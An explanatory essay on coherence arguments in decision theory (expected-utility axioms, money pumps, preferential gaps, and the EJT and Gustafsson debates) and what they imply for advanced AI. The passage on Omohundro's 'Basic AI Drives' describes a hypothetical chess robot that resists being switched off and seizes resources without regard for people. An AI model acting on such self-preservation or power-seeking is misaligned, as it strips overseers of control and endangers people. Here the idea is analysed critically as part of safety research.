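# Coherence, Intelligence and Bargaining in Artificial Agents

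## What coherence means and why it is expected of artificial agents

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit together well enough for an observer to describe it as maximizing expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Bales then replaces pounds with utilities, since people want things other than money.

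Economists have used expected-utility maximization as their standard model of rational choice since the 1940s. Since 2007, some writers on AI safety have also predicted that a capable enough AI system will end up behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever engineers build it from. If that's right, people can know something important about such systems before anyone builds one. Critics have disputed nearly every step of the reasoning.

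### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms for the expected-utility description to fit. The agent chooses among lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and pX + (1−p)Y is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

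1. Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. Someone choosing lunch prefers the soup, prefers the sandwich, or likes them exactly equally.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice.
3. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Let X be dinner at a good restaurant across town, Y dinner at home and Z a fatal crash on the way. If the risk of a crash is small enough the diner drives, and if it's large enough she stays in.
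4. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. A traveller who prefers the train to the bus still prefers a train ticket after hearing that there's a 30% chance the whole trip is off.

The theorem is that if preferences satisfy all four axioms, they can be represented by a utility function. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, this is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. The converse also holds, so preferences that violate any of the axioms have no such function.

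Utilities can be derived from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose her best outcome is a week in Rome, with utility 1, and her worst is a week at work, with utility 0. If she likes a certain week of camping exactly as much as a 60% chance of Rome (with work otherwise), camping has utility 0.6. By independence, a coin flip between Rome and camping is worth the same to her as a coin flip between Rome and that 60% chance of Rome. The second flip gives her an 80% chance of Rome overall, and 0.8 is also the expected utility of the first flip. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and she ranks lotteries by that chance.

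An agent can be coherent without calculating expected utilities. Bales distinguishes the claim that an AI system will contain an explicit utility function and calculate with it from the weaker claim that it will act as if it did, and points out that the weaker claim is enough to predict what the system will do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage and others extended the approach to cases more like a horse race, where the agent has to supply its own degrees of belief. Coherence therefore also requires that these degrees of belief obey the probability axioms: no probability is below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

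### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. It rules out a third possibility, in which the agent lacks a strict preference but is not indifferent. The requirement can look trivial because an agent faced with two options has to do something, but it can act without having a preference or being indifferent.

Slightly improving one option can show whether a lack of preference is indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If one pot gains a dollar, she will prefer it, because she was indifferent and liked the two pots equally. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If a dollar is added to the egg, she very likely still has no preference, in which case she wasn't indifferent to begin with. If she had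 liked the egg and the album equally, and she likes the egg plus a dollar more than the egg alone, transitivity would make her prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album.

She has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. In symbols, neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. The procedure that gave camping a utility of 0.6 does not work for a person with gaps. She might prefer camping to a 40% chance of Rome, prefer an 80% chance of Rome to camping, and have no preference at any probability in between, so no single number represents the utility of camping for her.

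A person with a preferential gap between two options still has it when forced to choose. She may pick arbitrarily, but so may an indifferent person, so even a hundred choices between the same two options won't distinguish them. This matters for artificial agents because Bales and others read an AI system's preferences as dispositions to choose, without assuming anything about its inner states. On that reading, a gap is still a real feature of the system, but it shows only in the pattern of its choices across sweetened and unsweetened versions of the options.

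### The coherence argument

The forecast about AI rests on an argument with two premises.

1. Any agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
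3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish the first premise, though people often cite it as if it did. It shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but not that an agent that breaks them will suffer losses. The link to losses has to come from separate arguments about money pumps (sequences of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leave it worse off by its own standards) and Dutch books (sets of bets, each acceptable given the agent's beliefs, that together guarantee a loss). The second premise is a prediction about engineering, that developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and giving things up for nothing looks like incompetence. Bales adds a further, easily overlooked premise,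 that knowing a system behaves as an expected-utility maximizer helps predict what it will do.

The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could improve itself. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He explains his reasoning most clearly in the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). The classical approach derived the decision rule from axioms, but Omohundro thought this was inadequate for machines because a system that evolved in some complicated way might have no reason to obey the axioms. He thought it was more convincing to show that breaking them makes an agent worse off. He therefore recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning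 anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. His simplest example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles.

Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Evolution removes that kind of behaviour only where the situation comes up often enough to matter, and birds had not encountered shiny bumpers often enough. He argued that a self-improving AI, by contrast, would inspect itself for every vulnerability it could find, including ones nobody had yet exploited. He therefore expected the economists' rational agent to be a much better model of AI systems than of people. He presented the idea to AI researchers in March 2008, in a talk later published as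 Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). There he added the important condition that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't use too many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, brought the argument to a much wider audience. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) works through everyday cases (pizza toppings, fruit, a hospital budget) and treats utilities and probabilities together. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Another page on the site, *Coherence theorems*, defines such theorems as results showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must look consistent in some way, or else the agent suffers some penalty. The essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that its demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not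 proofs, and he grants in the main text that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve.

The conclusion also became weaker as it spread. Omohundro described coherence as a limit that self-improving systems approach. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* claims that strong enough optimization should remove any violation of coherence that humans could predict in advance, which leaves room for violations too subtle for humans to spot. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, claims only that there is a pressure towards coherence, which may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Levine's version, from September 2026, is that competition may select over time for agents that people can model well as maximizing an objective. An AI system with an elaborate preference cycle would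 count against Omohundro's claim but barely against Grace's.

People care about this conclusion because of what they have inferred from it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. His example in the talks is a robot built only to play chess. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more matter, energy, space and time, because these would help it win more games, and it has no built-in reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Omohundro thought that seeking survival and power follows from maximizing almost any utility function, even if nobody programs it in, so a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still be harmful. The argument is weakest where it moves from "maximizes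 some utility function" to "pursues a goal out in the world" because, as AI Impacts notes, any history of behaviour maximizes a utility function that ranks that history highest.

### What "incoherent" can mean

People use the word for at least three failings, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

An agent can violate the preference axioms. Bales gives the example of a three-member company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences may be transitive, yet the board violates transitivity because it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

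An agent is incoherent if its beliefs violate the probability axioms, for instance by giving a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin a 99% chance of heads and a 1% chance of tails.

An agent can also behave erratically, choosing differently from one attempt to the next although nothing relevant has changed. Language models often do this because they usually produce text partly by chance, and some machine-learning researchers call this incoherence too. But erratic behavior doesn't imply a violation of the axioms, nor does a violation imply erratic behavior. The board above could hold the same votes every week for a year, with the same results, and remain intransitive. An agent that flips a coin between two options it likes equally is unpredictable but breaks no axiom. Experiments can make the two hard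 to tell apart. If a system splits its choices evenly between X and Y, and continues to do so after someone improves X slightly, it may have a preferential gap or it may just be noisy. It is therefore best to use "coherence" only for the axioms of preference and probability, and "erratic" for variation between attempts.

"Intelligence" needs similar care, because some definitions rule out incoherent intelligent systems from the start, which leaves nothing to investigate. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. On that definition, a system without a stable goal isn't intelligent, however much it can do.

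A more useful working definition is success across many tasks and environments. Bales takes a similar approach to artificial general intelligence, asking whether a system can perform creative, scientific, economic, political and military cognitive tasks at a level roughly comparable to humans. He doesn't assume that one underlying ability explains them all. Levine describes a related measure, the "time horizon" of an AI system, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) at which the system succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks, it rose from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026. Measuring it doesn't require deciding what the systems want or believe.

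Under this definition, somebody other than the agent sets the standard for each task, whereas the coherence argument concerns losses by the agent's own standards. An agent could therefore do well on one count and badly on the other. This drawback seems worth accepting, because the definition leaves open whether incoherence ruins performance or hardly matters, so the question can be tested against evidence.

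Three questions follow. The first is whether mathematics, training, competition or anything else forces capable artificial agents to be coherent. The second is whether an incoherent agent can be intelligent, in the sense of succeeding across many tasks and environments. The third is whether agents with different goals need coherence in order to bargain. Textbook models of bargaining give every party a utility function, yet boards like the one Bales describes routinely negotiate contracts.

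## Arguments that incoherent preferences lead to losses

Philosophers who argue that breaking the axioms leads to losses have mostly taken one axiom at a time and designed a money pump for an agent that breaks only that axiom.

### Cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an academic in 1955 whose dean has offered her a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and for the same reason she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean has all three contracts and lets her swap for $20 each time. She pays to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate professor, then back to full professor. She now holds the contract she started with and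 is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

The price has to be low enough for her to accept. Gustafsson assumes that such a price exists, on the grounds that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. The payment has to be in something she cares about, whether or not that is money, because giving money away isn't irrational if she doesn't mind losing it.

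In this story she treats each swap as if it were her last choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this, and Gustafsson agrees that the simple version isn't convincing. An exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money from almost anyone, so a pump reveals a fault in her preferences only if she knows every offer in advance.

If she does know, she can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from it. At the third swap she would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second swap would leave her a full professor and $60 poorer. She would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so she would refuse the second swap. She therefore makes only the first swap, because she prefers keeping the assistant professorship, even after paying $20, to what she had.

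In 2020 Gustafsson and fellow philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works against people who reason like this, in which the exploiter asks for the money first. Suppose the academic holds the full professorship and the dean tells her he will make these offers in order.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to end the meeting | Full professorship, $20 poorer | She hears offer 2 |
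| 2. Swap to associate professor, free | Associate professorship | She hears offer 3 |
| 3. Swap to assistant professor, free | Assistant professorship | Full professorship, nothing paid |

At offer 3 she would take the assistant professorship. So at offer 2 she is choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. At offer 1 she is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers. If her preferences stay cyclic when small sums of money are involved, the dean can extend the series of offers until she pays more than a million dollars at the start.

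Rabinowicz had already published a pump in 2000 that works even against an agent with foresight, in which the exploiter repeats offers that the agent has turned down. But that pump requires the agent to predict that she will act rationally even in situations she could reach only by acting irrationally, and it's not obvious why she should. The 2020 pump avoids this problem because backward induction tells her to accept the first offer, which ends the meeting. Suppose she could reach offer 3 without having made a mistake. She would then take the assistant professorship, but that would make refusing offer 2 a mistake, so she can't have reached offer 3 without one. The same reasoning applies to offer 2, so she only has to expect herself to act rationally as long as she hasn't yet made a mistake.

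One could object that paying the $20 is sensible, since she knows she won't stick with the full professorship if she stays. Gustafsson accepts this, but he criticizes the preferences that put her in a position where paying is sensible.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that people with cyclic preferences can protect themselves by avoiding any option that could lead, through later choices they'd be permitted to make, to a result they would never have picked from the full list at the start. The academic would never pick "full professorship minus $20" from a list that also included the full professorship for free, so she refuses offer 1. Gustafsson answers that the backward-induction argument still shows her refusal to be irrational, and he adds a more elaborate pump designed to work against people who follow Ahmed's rule. Ahmed replies that in the basic pump she still has her $20, irrational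 or not. Gustafsson dismisses this as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, which is fair given what he is trying to prove. But whether she keeps the $20 matters a great deal to the forecast about AI, which is that capable systems won't throw things away.

### Allais preferences and Independence

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of Independence in 1953. It involves four lotteries, which pay out as follows.

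| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they'll probably get nothing either way and L4 has the bigger prize. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. L1 and L2 differ in the first two columns in exactly the way that L3 and L4 do. The 89% column is the same within each pair, so Independence requires people to ignore it.

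To turn this into a money pump, we can treat the first two columns as a single event with an 11% chance. If the event occurs, someone who holds L3 gets $1 million, and someone who holds L4 gets a gamble with a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Suppose the agent also prefers a sure $1 million to that gamble. She starts with L3 and pays $100 to swap it for L4, planning to take the gamble if the event occurs. If it doesn't occur, she gets nothing and has lost $100. If it does, she abandons her plan and pays another $100 to swap the gamble for the sure million. In both cases she has less than if she had kept L3.

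Foresight protects her in this version too, because she can see that she would swap back and therefore won't pay for L4. But the exploiter can again ask for the money first. This time she starts with L4, and he demands $100 to go away. If she refuses and the 11% event occurs, he will offer her the sure million in exchange for the gamble, free of charge. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to holding L3. She prefers L4 minus $100 to L3, so she pays. In effect, she has paid $100 to keep herself from accepting the later swap, though she could have kept L4 for nothing by refusing both offers.

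This pump relies on the extra preference for the sure million over the gamble, which, as Gustafsson notes, people with Allais preferences need not have. He therefore gives another pump that uses only the Allais preferences. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to leave her alone if she pays $100. If she refuses, the exploiter will offer after the toss to upgrade L3 to L4, or L2 to L1, for $200. She'd accept either upgrade, as long as her Allais preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $200 fee. But with or without the upgrades, her overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, so the upgrades only leave her $200 poorer. She can foresee this, so she pays $100 to avoid paying $200, when she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

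I find it hard to see what risk aversion could add in her defence here, because the odds are identical.

Gustafsson makes the same point about his formal version, where every unwelcome result in the cheaper option has an equally likely but worse counterpart in the more expensive one.

The axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is stronger than what these pumps establish. They work against an agent that prefers X to Y but reverses that preference when each is mixed with Z. The axiom also forbids indifference between the two mixtures. To rule that out, Gustafsson has to assume Completeness and Transitivity, along with a principle that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse.

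### Sticking to a plan

All these pumps rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this and defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute academic plans to refuse all three of the dean's offers, does so, and ends up with the full professorship and her $20. A resolute holder of L4 keeps the gamble when the 11% event occurs.

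Gustafsson responds that if the academic wants the assistant professorship, all things considered, when she reaches the last offer, then refusing it goes against her own preferences, which he thinks is irrational. The defender can say that she does better by following the plan than she would have done without one. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that at the last offer she prefers accepting the offer to following the plan.

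Adopting the plan may have changed her preferences, so that she now wants the full professorship most. She then escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the pump was meant to show she should do. For the same reason, Gustafsson isn't troubled by the finding that real people don't let others exploit them indefinitely. Alternatively, adopting the plan may leave her unable to deviate from it. In that case she had an option to bind herself that wasn't among the dean's offers, and he could make that option expensive enough for her to reject it.

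She might instead care about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. The last offer is then "assistant professorship, having broken my plan", which she may like less than the full professorship. Gustafsson replies that she has no reason to stick to a decision just because she made it, and that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people can rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. But without some restriction, anyone could describe outcomes so finely that no sequence of choices would count as a violation.

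Only some of these replies apply to AI. If a system drops its cycles to avoid losing money, it becomes more coherent, as Omohundro predicted. The other replies mostly concern what it is irrational to do or to care about, and a developer who trains a system to carry out its plans doesn't have to agree with them. If the system sticks to its plans and loses nothing, nobody has a reason to fix it. But resolute choice requires an agent with cycles to sometimes refuse what it prefers at that moment.

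### Continuity and endless offers

Gustafsson illustrates violations of Continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Suppose she holds a lottery that almost certainly gives her two bars and otherwise kills her. She will pay some fixed amount to swap it for two bars for certain, whether the risk of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect the same fee for removing an arbitrarily small risk.

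He does remove it, though, so she gets something for her money. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money-pump argument, and a rule he mentions shows why it can't be made into a full one. An agent following this rule always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of the worst outcome, breaks ties by the chance of the next-worst outcome, and so on up. The rule satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity, yet nobody can pump the agent for a sure loss. So the first premise of the coherence argument, read strictly, is false even for agents with complete preferences. The exception is mild, because people could predict such an agent about as easily as they could predict an expected-utility maximizer.

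Critics also object that money pumps prove too much. In one example, an exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, but if she accepts every one, she must return it all and pay a penalty. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept each trade, and so to end up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that she can't be required to accept every trade, because if she were required to accept all the later ones, accepting the first would lead to the penalty, so she should refuse it. He only sketches what she should do instead.

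### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem applies to policies, which are rules that fix what an agent will do for each thing it might observe. A policy is dominated if another policy does better in some possible state of the world and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the states) that gives every state a probability above zero.

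For example, a stallholder must choose what to sell tomorrow without knowing the weather. Umbrellas earn her 4 units of utility if it rains and 0 if it's sunny, written (4, 0). Sunglasses earn (0, 4) and newspapers earn (1, 1). If she tosses a coin to choose between umbrellas and sunglasses, her expected utility is 2 in either case, so the coin toss dominates newspapers.

Now let r be the probability of rain. Umbrellas have an expected utility of 4r, sunglasses 4(1 − r) and newspapers 1. Whatever r is, either 4r or 4(1 − r) is at least 2, so no prior makes newspapers the best choice. If newspapers earned (3, 3) instead, no mixture of the other two would dominate them, and they would be the best choice for any r between 1/4 and 3/4. The theorem guarantees that a policy is undominated exactly when some prior makes it a best choice. On a graph of every available policy and mixture, with utility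 in the rain on one axis and utility in the sun on the other, the undominated ones lie along the upper-right edge. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it with no policy beyond the line, and the line's slope gives the odds of rain at which that point is a best choice.

This is closer to what the coherence argument needs, but the example assumes that the stallholder already has utilities that put umbrellas in the rain and newspapers in the sun on one scale. The figure of 2 is also an average over the coin toss, since on any day she earns 4 or 0. If she hates going home with nothing, in a way that expected utility doesn't capture, she might still want the newspapers. The theorem derives her probabilities by assuming that she already judges coin tosses by their expected utility.

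### What the cited theorems establish

Writers on AI safety have often referred to "coherence theorems" without specifying which ones they mean. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the results they cite for a theorem that states the first premise of the coherence argument and found none.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
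|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | No connection to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that violate the probability axioms expose an agent to a guaranteed loss | No constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | No connection to losses or preferences |
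| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some prior | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

EJT also criticizes Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro inferred that because cyclic preferences lead to losses, an agent without vulnerabilities must rank all its options in order. But an agent can have no cycles and still lack such a ranking. Suppose it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. Its preferences contain no cycle, but they violate Transitivity, which would require it to prefer X to Z. Omohundro's inference also requires Completeness, which he hadn't argued for.

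Indifference can cause a similar problem, although defenders of money pumps have an answer in that case. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. She has no cycle of strict preferences, so the dean's offers wouldn't work on her. But suppose the number of lumps depends on which of three events occurs.

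| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

In event 1, the first gamble gives her a cup she prefers to the one she would get from the second. In events 2 and 3, she likes the two gambles' cups equally, so she should prefer the first gamble overall. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. She now has a strict cycle, so an exploiter can use the upfront pump. This doesn't work on the agent with a gap between X and Z, because that agent doesn't like them equally. Gustafsson excludes that agent only through his separate pump for Completeness.

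Gustafsson states that his argument for Transitivity relies on Completeness, his argument for Independence relies on both, and his argument for Continuity relies on all three. EJT contends that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid every pump for Completeness by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. He infers that if money pumps fail to establish Completeness, they haven't established the other axioms either.

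That is right for the axioms in the form that the representation theorem requires, but the pumps against strict cycles, the sugar preferences and Allais preferences don't use Completeness, so having gaps elsewhere doesn't protect an agent from them. Refusing to go back on earlier choices also means that an agent with a cycle has to turn down something it wants. An agent with gaps and no cycles never has to act against a preference to follow EJT's rule, as he proves for agents that know the offers in advance and have transitive strict preferences.

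### Replies to the survey

Many readers objected to the title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the cited results are obviously theorems and obviously relevant to coherence. He compared the post to one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that disputed the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. To Habryka, a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. EJT answered that people can use the phrase however they like, but that the first premise of the coherence argument is still false.

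This part of the dispute is mostly about words. Coherence theorems exist by Habryka's definition, and they apply to any agent that meets their conditions, such as having complete preferences. But they can't show that an AI system will meet those conditions.

Habryka also doubted that the cited writers believed anything as strong as the claim under attack. He said nobody would care if a powerful AI satisfied the axioms everywhere except in some trivial case that never arises. But EJT's target is weaker than Habryka thought. The target is the claim that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. If such an agent wouldn't do so in any possible situation, it refutes the claim, whatever situations it actually meets.

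Some commenters raised a more substantial objection, arguing that the complete class theorem applies after all. One of them, Lucius, said that decision theory treats agents as black boxes and deals only with what they do. If an agent resolves gaps in its preferences as it goes along and acts consistently with its earlier choices, its behaviour may look just like that of an agent with complete preferences.

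EJT replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money and has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Nobody can predict whether it will stop without first specifying what its preferences are about, and anyone who has done that can also observe gaps in those preferences from the outside. He conceded that after enough varied choices, an agent following his rule would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but thought that this might take a very long time or never happen.

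Habryka also asked for a concrete example, which didn't seem foolish, of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. EJT replied that he was working on it.

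## Formal models of agents with incomplete preferences

The example Thornley (EJT) gives Habryka works only if preferential gaps don't make an agent worse off. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms don't settle this, so the dispute depends on his money pump for Completeness, which uses a very small decision tree.

### The pump for Completeness

The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. For the woman who can't compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album, A is the egg plus a dollar, A− is the egg alone and B is the album. She starts with the egg and the dollar. Her first choice is whether to keep them, in which case she has no further choice, or swap both for the album. If she swaps, her second choice is whether to keep the album or swap it for the egg alone.

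At each choice, she has no preference between what she holds and what she could swap it for, so her preferences allow her to swap both times. She would then have only the egg, when she could have had the egg and the dollar. If she tosses a fair coin at each choice, this happens a quarter of the time.

Unlike the academic with cyclic preferences, the egg's owner can refuse either swap without going against her preferences. Her preferences also allow the loss, so whether she suffers it depends on how she chooses when she has no preference.

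Yudkowsky thought this was enough to exploit her. He told Thornley that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would have no grounds to object.

Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. When the owner swaps for the album (B), she turns down the egg and the dollar (A). She likes the egg alone (A−) less than that, so she keeps the album at the second choice. She can end up with A or B but never with A−. The policy doesn't make her act against a preference, because she had none between the album and the egg alone.

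To follow it, she has to remember what she has turned down. Someone else with the same preferences who has always owned the album may accept the egg alone, so the two can respond differently to the same offer.

Foresight can also protect an agent from a money pump, as one commenter's example shows. Suppose an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with a preferential gap between X and Z. It chooses Z over X, pays a penny to swap Z for Y, and pays another to swap Y for X, so it ends up with X but two pennies poorer. Thornley's policy would stop it from taking Y, which it likes less than the X it turned down, but only by making it refuse something it prefers to Z. Thornley replied that an agent that knows the offers in advance can see that choosing Z leads to X minus two pennies, and so takes X at the start. Transitive strict preferences would also prevent the problem, because the agent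 would then prefer X to Z.

Yudkowsky objected that a rock can't be exploited either, and asked for an example of something powerful that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. Another commenter suggested an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only when the first has at least as many of both fruits and more of at least one. The commenter asked how an expected-utility maximizer would outcompete this agent.

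### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023) turned the defence into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also avoids the sure losses and missed sure gains that its preferences permit but don't compel. The egg's owner is unexploitable however she chooses, but she is opportunistic only if something stops her from making the second swap.

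Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Maximality, the usual rule for incomplete preferences, allows any option unless the agent prefers another available one. Bradley's Strong Maximality removes every option the agent likes less than another, then anything it likes exactly as much as an option already removed. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and juice, and has a preferential gap between tea and juice. Maximality lets her choose juice, but Strong Maximality removes coffee and then juice, leaving tea.

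Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons leads back to its starting point if any of them is strict. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes, doesn't have Suzumura consistent preferences. The tea drinker does, although her preferences aren't transitive.

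Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans. At each choice, a plan is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start, the owner's plan to swap twice fails the first condition because she prefers keeping the egg and the dollar to ending with the egg alone. If she takes the album, both remaining plans meet the first condition. The second condition then requires her to keep the album, because of the two plans, only that one was acceptable at the start. The second condition applies only to the choice among plans that meet the first, so it never requires her to act against a preference.

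How well the rule protects an agent depends partly on how the agent plans. Petersen considers agents that look only at the next step and three kinds that plan ahead.

| Kind of agent | How it chooses | What holds if its preferences are Suzumura consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Compares only the immediate options | Unexploitable when outcomes are certain, using Strong Maximality alone |
| Naive | Picks its favourite plan at each point, and may change plans later | Opportunistic under certainty, and under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
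| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backwards | Opportunistic under certainty and uncertainty, even without that condition |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and sticks to it | Opportunistic by construction, so Petersen omits a formal proof |

The last three rows assume Dynamic Strong Maximality, and the results under uncertainty also assume that preferences stay the same over time. The condition on the naive agent excludes cases in which someone predicts what the agent will do later and acts on the prediction beforehand. Agents with complete preferences need the same condition.

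Sophisticated agents face an extra difficulty, because with a gap at the last choice they have no single prediction to work back from. Petersen adopts Rabinowicz's solution, in which the agent considers each possibility separately. If the owner would keep the album at the last choice, her first choice is between the egg with the dollar and the album, and she may choose either. If she would take the egg alone, her first choice is between the egg with the dollar and the egg without it, so she keeps what she has. This works here, but Petersen proves that in some trees an agent who uses this method with only Strong Maximality is not opportunistic. Dynamic Strong Maximality solves this problem.

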